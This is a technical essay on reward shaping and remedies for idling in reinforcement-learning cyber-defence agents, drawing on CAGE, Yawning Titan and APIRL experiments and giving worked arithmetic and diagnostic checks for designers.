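Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final one doesn't change the best policy, but it can change what the agent tries first. For example, in a ten-node network, using the number of clean nodes as the potential instead of minus the number of compromised nodes raises every potential by 10. Standing still then earns nothing when all ten nodes are compromised and loses 0.1 points per step when the network is clean. Restoring a node still earns 0.99 points more than standing still.

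Müller and Kudenko worked out how to choose such an offset. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which adds b to each extra reward before the last step, and they set

b = (1 − γ) × (starting value estimate) − (base reward of an ordinary step)

With this choice, a newly tried action looks better than an untried one exactly when its original extra reward was positive. The offset removes the distortion caused by the base reward and the starting estimates, but not the 0.1 points for standing still at a potential of −10. Müller and Kudenko avoid this reward for standing still separately, by scaling their original potentials to between 0 and 1.

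Their experiments show how much the starting estimates can matter. On a 25-by-25 grid, they first used the true value of each cell as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can offer. An agent whose estimates all started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose estimates started at −1 or +1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

They then used a potential based on distance to the goal. When the agent received a reward just at the goal, it learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the offset matched its starting estimates. When it lost 1 point per step instead, some runs with the matching offset learned very quickly and others failed altogether. If the agent's estimates start at 0, this offset lowers the potential by 20, so resetting the potential to zero at the time limit gives the agent a large reward. In the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a cell where the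 time limit had ended an earlier episode.

The offset also affected DQN agents. In Mountain Car, every step loses 1 point, and the potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, which cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, which gives +1 for every step a pole stays upright, offsets of zero or below helped, and positive ones led to almost complete failure. No runs in these two tasks got stuck the way some did on the grid.

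None of these tasks involves security. The method needs the base reward to be about the same on most steps, so it suits a defender with a sparse reward better than one penalized for each compromised node. That penalty changes with the state of the network, so a single constant can't cancel it.

### When the base reward favours idling

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward, even when that policy is a bad one. In Yawning Titan's published reward table, waiting while three of ten nodes are compromised earns 0.5 points and restoring a node loses 1. Suppose a designer tries to correct this with a potential of −2 per compromised node, with γ = 1 for simplicity. Restoring a node then earns −1 + 2 = 1 point, so it looks better than waiting. But the defender loses 2 points when the next node is compromised, which cancels the 2 points added for restoring.

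A new agent may restore more often at first, because the reward for restoring comes immediately and the loss comes later. As it learns about the later loss, it will gradually return to the policy that earns the most under the base reward. Anyone who sees a shaped agent become passive late in training should check the base reward before adjusting the potential.

### When the defender sees only part of the network

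The potential in these examples depends on the number of compromised nodes, which a defender rarely knows. Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether a suitable potential can exist when the defender sees only part of the network.

The cancellation argument partly answers that question, because it requires only one potential value per step, whatever the agent can see. In a simulator, the training program can compute the potential from the true state, just as it computes the reward, and the trained defender never needs it. On a real network, the program can compute a potential from the defender's observations. These values cancel in the same way if the last one is zero. The first value remains, but the agent can't affect it because the first observation arrives before the agent acts. It is still unclear whether such a potential helps the agent learn.

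Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged could still teach an agent to idle while it is learning. Suppose the potential is minus the number of compromises the defender knows about. A defender that analyses a host and finds an infection loses about a point, which it gets back only when it cleans the host, while a defender that never looks loses nothing. The loss and the gain cancel in the end, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to clean hosts reliably could first learn to stop looking for infections, which is a form of idling.

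Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, tested a potential of this kind in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. It was a negative threat score based on what the defender could see, with more weight for severe compromises and important hosts. They used it as a comparison for their own method, in which a language model occasionally recommends a response for newly compromised hosts. During training, the agent receives up to 0.01 extra points for choosing the recommended action or a related one. These are the average scores after 300,000 training steps:

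| | Plain PPO | Best potential-based version | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The potential-based agents finished behind plain PPO in three of the four settings, even though the table gives their results at the best of three shaping strengths. In CAGE 2 they had been slightly ahead after 100,000 steps. The paper doesn't say whether the potential was zero at the end of each episode. If it was, the shaping can't have changed which policy was best, and the lower scores would reflect slower learning or chance. Training was also short, since McFadden and colleagues' MiniCAGE agents needed 2 million steps or more to level off. The study doesn't report what the agents did, so we can't tell whether they avoided looking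 for infections.

The advice bonus isn't potential-based, and Martinez and colleagues don't claim that it preserves the best policy. In principle, a defender could let attackers take over hosts in order to collect it. But losing even a user host in CAGE 2 carries a penalty of 0.1 points per step, ten times the largest bonus, so the defender would lose more reward than it gained unless the training program had scaled the penalties down first. An extra reward that isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy can still be harmless if it is small enough compared with the penalties an agent might incur to collect it.

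### Shaping against an attacker that learns

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, got better results from a potential that they didn't design by hand. A defender trained only against scripted attackers may fail against an unfamiliar one, so they trained attackers and defenders in turn, using a procedure called the double oracle algorithm:

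1. Play every available defender against every available attacker and record the scores.
2. Work out the best mixture of defenders and the best mixture of attackers, meaning mixtures from which neither side gains by switching to another policy on the list.
3. Train a new defender against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of defenders.
4. Add the new policies to the list and start again, until neither side can find an improvement.

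Each round requires a lot of training, so Palmer and colleagues wanted to reuse what earlier agents had learned. They took the value function of an earlier agent, its estimate V of the return to expect from each situation, and used it as the potential for the next one. The shaped reward is then

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V is accurate, this measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the earlier defender would have expected. Suppose the earlier defender expected to lose 20 points from the current situation. The new defender restores a host for a 1-point penalty and reaches a situation where the expected loss is 15. At γ = 0.99, its shaped reward is −1 − 14.85 + 20 = +4.15. If it instead waits, loses 1 point to the attacker and reaches a situation where the expected loss is 25, its shaped reward is −5.75. Without shaping, both steps would score −1, and the new defender would have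 to learn the difference over many later steps.

This potential also avoids part of the problem with incomplete information, because a defender's value function normally takes the defender's own observations as input. But it reflects the opponents the earlier agent faced, so it may give bad guidance at first against an attacker with new tactics, though it won't change which response is best.

That guarantee was the reason for choosing this form of shaping. The double oracle algorithm approaches an equilibrium only if each new policy is a good response to the actual game, and with an arbitrary bonus, agents would be responding to a different game. Grześ reports that other researchers have proved a matching result for several agents learning at once: potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. He adds that the potential must again be zero at the end of an episode.

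Palmer and colleagues ran the procedure in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4, with several existing training methods competing to supply each new policy. They report that shaped agents can settle on significantly stronger defences than unshaped ones. Attackers that were still learning also struggled to find new tactics that worked against the resulting defenders.

Some of the time saved came from starting each new agent from an already trained one. In CAGE 2, however, the procedure converged only after extra rounds of full-length training, in which the attackers started from random neural networks.

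## What else can designers do about idling?

The remedy depends on why the agent idles. If waiting earns the most reward, the designer has to change the base reward. If another policy would earn more, the designer can keep the base reward but has to change the training.

| Remedy | Cause it treats | New fault it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward for reaching the goal | Base reward favours waiting | Needless restores |
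| Budget for restores instead of a price | Base reward favours waiting | Neglect if the budget is too small |
| Demonstrations | Learned idling | Copied blind spots |
| Easier tasks and varied starting states | Learned idling | Habits that don't suit the full task |
| Sustained exploration | Learned idling | Disruptive random actions |
| Action costs phased in | Learned idling | Overuse of the action at first |
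| Removing the null action | Neither | Useless activity |

### Reward the goal itself

Bates and colleagues (2026) advise designers to use sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default, such as +1 for every step on which the network is clean, provided the agent receives them often in training. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice, drawn from a workshop of 25 specialists. The two papers share authors, so their recommendations are not independent.

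Both papers attribute the success of sparse rewards partly to the defender starting with a clean or nearly clean network, where it can earn the reward almost at once. Suppose instead that a ten-node network starts with three nodes compromised, and an untrained agent picks at random from 11 equally likely actions, which are scanning and restoring each of the ten nodes. Even if the attacker does nothing, the chance that the agent's next three actions clean the network is (3/11) × (2/11) × (1/11), or about 0.5%. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better in every field.

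Removing the penalty for a restore can also make the agent intervene too much. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account.

One way to avoid idling is to define the goal as a network that is both clean and usable. The defender then earns +1 on a step only if the attacker holds no machine and every service is running. When a machine is infected, the defender earns 0 on that step whether it restores the machine or waits, so restoring loses nothing. When the network is clean, restoring a machine interrupts a service, so the defender loses the point.

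### Set a budget instead of a price

A designer who can't justify a price for restores may still know how many the network's users will tolerate. Suppose the limit is an average of five per episode. Let G be the return without any restore penalty (and without discounting, for simplicity), and let N be the number of restores. The task is to maximise the average of G while keeping the average of N at or below 5. The Lagrangian combines the two:

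L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[N] − 5)

Here π is the policy, E means the average over episodes, and λ is a multiplier that can't fall below zero. For a fixed λ, this is ordinary training with a penalty of λ per restore. The difference is that the training program adjusts the penalty after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average restores − 5))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *TCRL* (2026), a method for training agents to respect safety limits under attack, alternates in this way between improving the policy and updating the multipliers.

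With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 1, a batch that averages 16 restores raises λ to 2.1. A batch that averages two lowers it from 1 to 0.7, and an agent that never restores brings it from 1 to zero after two batches. The penalty for restoring therefore falls when the agent idles. In CAGE 2, where the agent loses 0.1 points per step for an infected user host, the losses a restore prevents equal its penalty after 21 steps at λ = 2.1, after 7 steps at λ = 0.7 and immediately at λ = 0.

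The budget may be too small. Suppose it allows five restores per episode, but eight infections occur, and restoring them would save 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The multiplier λ settles between 3 and 4, so only the first five restores are worthwhile, and the agent neglects the other three infections to stay within the budget. The designer can estimate from the final λ that a sixth restore would save about 3 points.

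An agent can always meet a limit on restores by never restoring, but it may be unable to meet two limits at once. Suppose the designer also allows at most one infected machine to go unrestored per episode, and gives this limit its own multiplier μ. If the agent restores n of the eight infected machines, it exceeds the first limit by n − 5 and the second by 7 − n. These add up to 2 for any n, so λ + μ grows by at least 0.2 per batch. After 1,000 batches the two multipliers total at least 200, and the penalties far outweigh the rest of the reward.

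The designer can cap the multipliers, but a low cap may leave the limit unenforced. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) derives a minimum penalty for keeping violations within a chosen tolerance in a power system. If the limits contradict each other, no penalty can enforce them all, and the designer has to relax one of them.

A budget can also cause learned idling. In CAGE 2, 13 of the 145 choices are restores, so an agent choosing at random makes about nine restores per 100 steps. That raises λ by 0.4 per batch before the agent has learned which host to restore. Keeping λ at zero early in training avoids this. The budget also limits only the average, so an agent could make ten restores in half of all episodes and none in the rest. A strict limit for each episode needs a separate rule.

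### Help the agent before it gives up

The next four remedies leave the final reward unchanged. The case for them below is mostly arithmetic, not evidence from trained defenders.

Demonstrations give the agent competent behaviour to copy before it learns by trial and error. A simple hand-written defender could supply them. Suppose the right restore is worth 4 points more than any other choice and the agent picks it with probability p. Its advantage is 4(1 − p), so the average push on its score is

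4p(1 − p)

This is about 0.03 for an untrained agent choosing among 145 actions, and rises to 1 once copying has raised p to one half. The agent will also copy the demonstrator's mistakes. If the base reward favours waiting, later training will gradually undo the copying, just as it undoes the effect of potential-based shaping.

Designers can start training on easier tasks, where early attempts are more likely to succeed. In the 13-host example, restoring the one infected host saves 5 points and every restore carries a 1-point penalty, so a random restore loses points on average. With four hosts, it would gain 0.25 points on average. The agent can then learn to use its observations while restoring still gains points, before it moves to a larger network. Hicks and colleagues suggest increasing the size of the network during training to offset the difficulty of sparse rewards. They also note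 that changing the network can change the length of the agent's input, which a standard neural network can't accommodate. Neural networks that process each node's features separately handle this better.

Designers can get a similar effect without changing the network by varying the starting state. A defender can start some episodes with several hosts already infected, and an attacker can start a few steps from its target, then farther away in later episodes. A defender that always starts in an infected network may learn to restore machines even when they are healthy, so some episodes should start clean. Clean starts are also necessary if the reward is sparse, for the reason given above.

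With sustained exploration, the agent keeps trying actions it has come to undervalue. In Bates and colleagues' DQN experiments, the final share of random actions was 0.5%. Raising it to the software's default of 5% would let an agent try the right restore by chance ten times as often, but the agent would also take about five random actions per 100-step episode, some of which disrupt the network. Rewarding novelty is less direct, and it lowered scores when Bates and colleagues tested it in 2023.

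Phasing in action costs lets the agent learn what an action does before it has to pay for it. If a share q of its restores hit an infected host, each restore earns an average of

5q − c

where c is the current penalty. An agent choosing among 13 hosts at random has q = 1/13, so c should start below 0.38. The full penalty of 1 is safe only once more than 20% of restores hit an infected host. The designer can measure q during training and raise c accordingly, instead of following a fixed timetable.

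An agent that can restore without a penalty early in training may learn to do so constantly, so the later stages must be long enough to correct this. A DQN also stores past experience, including rewards calculated with the old penalties. The training program should recalculate those rewards, or the agent will learn from the old and new penalties at the same time.

### Removing the null action

Designers can remove the null action, but the agent can still choose actions that achieve nothing useful. An idle agent could switch to scanning in Yawning Titan, or to monitoring and analysing in CAGE 2, without losing any reward. If the designer removed every harmless action, the defender would have to interfere with healthy machines whenever the network was quiet.

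Hicks and colleagues recommend masking, which prevents the agent from choosing actions that are invalid in the current state and so saves training time. But sleeping is always valid, so the recommendation doesn't cover it. A designer could block sleep only while an alert indicates that the attacker has administrator access, but the agent would then have to respond to false alarms, and it could still choose a useless analysis.

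### Busywork in web testing

An experiment on web services shows how an agent that cannot choose to do nothing can still settle for harmless activity. In *APIRL*, Foley and Maffeis (2025) trained agents to find faults in REST APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to web services. At each step, the agent altered a request in one of 23 ways, such as duplicating a value or removing a parameter. An episode ended after ten steps, or earlier if the request caused a server error, which counted as a bug. The agents trained on a deliberately flawed application, with 10,000 episodes for each of its operations.

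The main reward was 10 points for a server error, 1 for a successful request and −1 for anything else, mostly invalid requests. Foley and Maffeis also tried other rewards and replaced their DQN algorithm with PPO:

| Agent | Points for error / success / invalid | Successful requests | Invalid requests | Server errors | Code covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | none | 88,048 | 14,423 | 1,019 | 81.3% |
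| DQN, main reward | 10 / 1 / −1 | 90,079 | 2,805 | 1,591 | 95.6% |
| DQN, uniform reward | 1 / 1 / −1 | 91,597 | 2,805 | 1,436 | 92.4% |
| DQN, success penalised | 1 / −1 / 1 | 90,222 | 4,531 | 1,037 | 90.7% |
| PPO, main reward | 10 / 1 / −1 | 100,086 | 0 | 728 | 85.7% |

The PPO agent sent the most successful requests but caused fewer errors than random choices did. Foley and Maffeis found that it mostly repeated the same sequences of actions. They suspect that PPO struggled as training moved between operations, while the DQN agent's stored experience helped it learn a more general strategy.

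The reward also encouraged repetition. Without discounting, ten safe requests earn 10 points, as much as finding a bug on the first request. With the DQN agent's discount factor of 0.9, ten safe requests are worth 6.5 points, while any run of safe requests that ends in a bug is worth exactly 10. A risky request that fails earns 2 points less than a safe one. Trying one risky request first, then sending safe ones if it fails, has a higher expected return than sending only safe requests if the risky request has at least a 36% chance of causing an error.

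Without discounting, the published counts work out to about 107,400 points for the PPO agent and about 103,200 for the DQN agent under the main reward. If both ran the same number of episodes, the PPO agent, which did busywork, scored slightly higher while causing less than half as many errors. Discounting would narrow that gap and might reverse it, because the DQN agent's errors ended episodes early. Lowering the 1-point reward for success would be a natural test, but the study varied the reward in other ways.

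Designers cannot reliably predict an agent's behaviour from the reward table alone. With the uniform reward, the agent caused 41% more errors than random choices did, even though it could have earned more by avoiding bugs. An immediate bug earns 1 point and ends the episode, while ten safe requests earn 6.5 points.

Foley and Maffeis also gave agents 10 points for running new parts of the application's code and 1 point for running parts already covered. A variant that rewarded only new code covered slightly more of the application's code (97.6% compared with 96.4%) but caused about half as many errors. The counts in these comparisons are numbers of requests, so they include repeated triggers of the same bug, and the published results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

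### Guidance for defenders

The bonus that Martinez and colleagues used discourages idling more directly than a general reward for a clean network. It applies only when a host is newly compromised and the defender takes a recommended action, so sleeping never earns it. After 100,000 training steps in CAGE 2, the advised agents scored −61.3 against B-line and −98.8 against Meander, compared with −89.7 and −139.9 for plain PPO. By 300,000 steps, both gaps had shrunk to less than 4 points, so the advice mainly sped up learning.

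The method is biased towards disruptive actions. When the language model's latest answer doesn't mention a newly compromised host, the program makes restoring it the top recommendation. That could encourage needless restores in a gym where restoring carries no penalty.

Dasgupta (2026), in *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, shaped the reward using each node's importance and whether it was compromised. The agent received this information periodically, and the experiments covered several layouts of a simulated company network. The abstract reports significantly faster learning and more effective defence but gives no figures. Weighting nodes by importance could make user hosts look expendable, as the standard CAGE 2 reward does.

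Neither study isolates idling. An agent may learn faster because it stops sleeping through attacks, or because it stops restoring the wrong machines.

### Checks before and after training

The cheapest check is to calculate the break-even point before training. If an action succeeds with probability q and then saves s points on each of n steps, it is worth its penalty c only when

q × s × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > c

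For a user host in CAGE 2 with 50 steps left and γ = 0.99, the saving is about 3.95 points. Ignoring the risk of spread, a defender must therefore pick the right host in more than a quarter of its restores to gain more points than it loses.

The calculation can expose ambiguity in a reward table. Hicks and colleagues describe a typical reward as −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring it and +0.1 for not intervening. If the −2 applies on every step that the host stays compromised, waiting scores −1.9 and restoring scores −1, so the defender should restore the host. If it applies only once, when the host is first compromised, waiting scores +0.1 on every later step, and restoring is worthwhile only if it prevents further compromises.

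Besides the hand-written defender, designers should also score three simple agents using the training reward and its discount factor: one that always does nothing, one that always scans and one that acts at random. If a trained agent scores close to the idle one, designers should check its actions, since it may be idling or it may be active but ineffective, as some of Dudman and Bull's CAGE 4 agents were.

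Action counts are much more informative when broken down by the state of the network. Suppose the attacker controls a machine on 20 of 100 steps, and two defenders each sleep on 80 steps. One defender could have acted on all 20 compromised steps and the other only when the network was clean, and their total counts would still be the same. The counts should also separate compromises that appeared in the agent's observations from those that didn't, because a defender can't respond to a compromise it has no way of knowing about.

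Varying one penalty at a time can help designers identify why an agent idles. In the CAGE 2 example, a defender that always picks the right host should keep restoring until the penalty for restoring approaches 4 points, while one that picks among 13 hosts at random should stop at about 0.3. An agent that stops restoring near 0.3 probably hasn't learned to choose its target, whereas one that stops near 4 is probably responding sensibly to the reward. Each penalty setting needs several training runs.

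Finally, designers should judge the agent by a measure that training didn't use. Hicks and colleagues recommend recording which hosts the attacker hits, how often and how. A separate measure of whether users can work would expose a defender that shuts everything down.

### Waiting or neglect?

Waiting is justified when acting now would do less good than acting later or not at all, given what the defender knows. Hicks and colleagues mention that Hammar and Stadler treat defence as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender decides at each step whether to intervene or keep watching.

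Suppose a user host is infected with probability b. Restoring it incurs a 1-point penalty and saves 5 points if it is infected, so restoring now is worth 5b − 1. Analysing it first takes one step, carries no penalty and, in this example, always reveals whether it is infected. The delay reduces the saving to 4.9 points, so analysing first and restoring only if the host is infected is worth 3.9b.

| Chance of infection | Ignore the host | Restore now | Analyse first |
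|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.5 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| 95% | 0 | 3.75 | 3.71 |

At 50%, a defender has a good reason to delay the restore if it is analysing the host, but not if it keeps sleeping. Restoring immediately is best only above about 91%. That threshold would be lower if the attacker were about to spread or if the analysis often missed infections.

Real policies are too complicated for such a table, but a designer can test them directly in a simulator. The designer saves the environment at a step where the agent waited, then runs it forward from there many times. In half the runs the agent waits again, and in the other half the program forces it to take the action that looks most useful. If acting gives clearly better results on the independent measures, the agent was neglecting the problem.

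The forced action must depend only on information the agent had. Otherwise, a reasonable decision will look wrong because of an infection nobody could have detected. The designer should also repeat the test with the hand-written defender taking over after the forced action, because restoring a host can look useless when it was worthwhile if the agent then lets the attacker back in.
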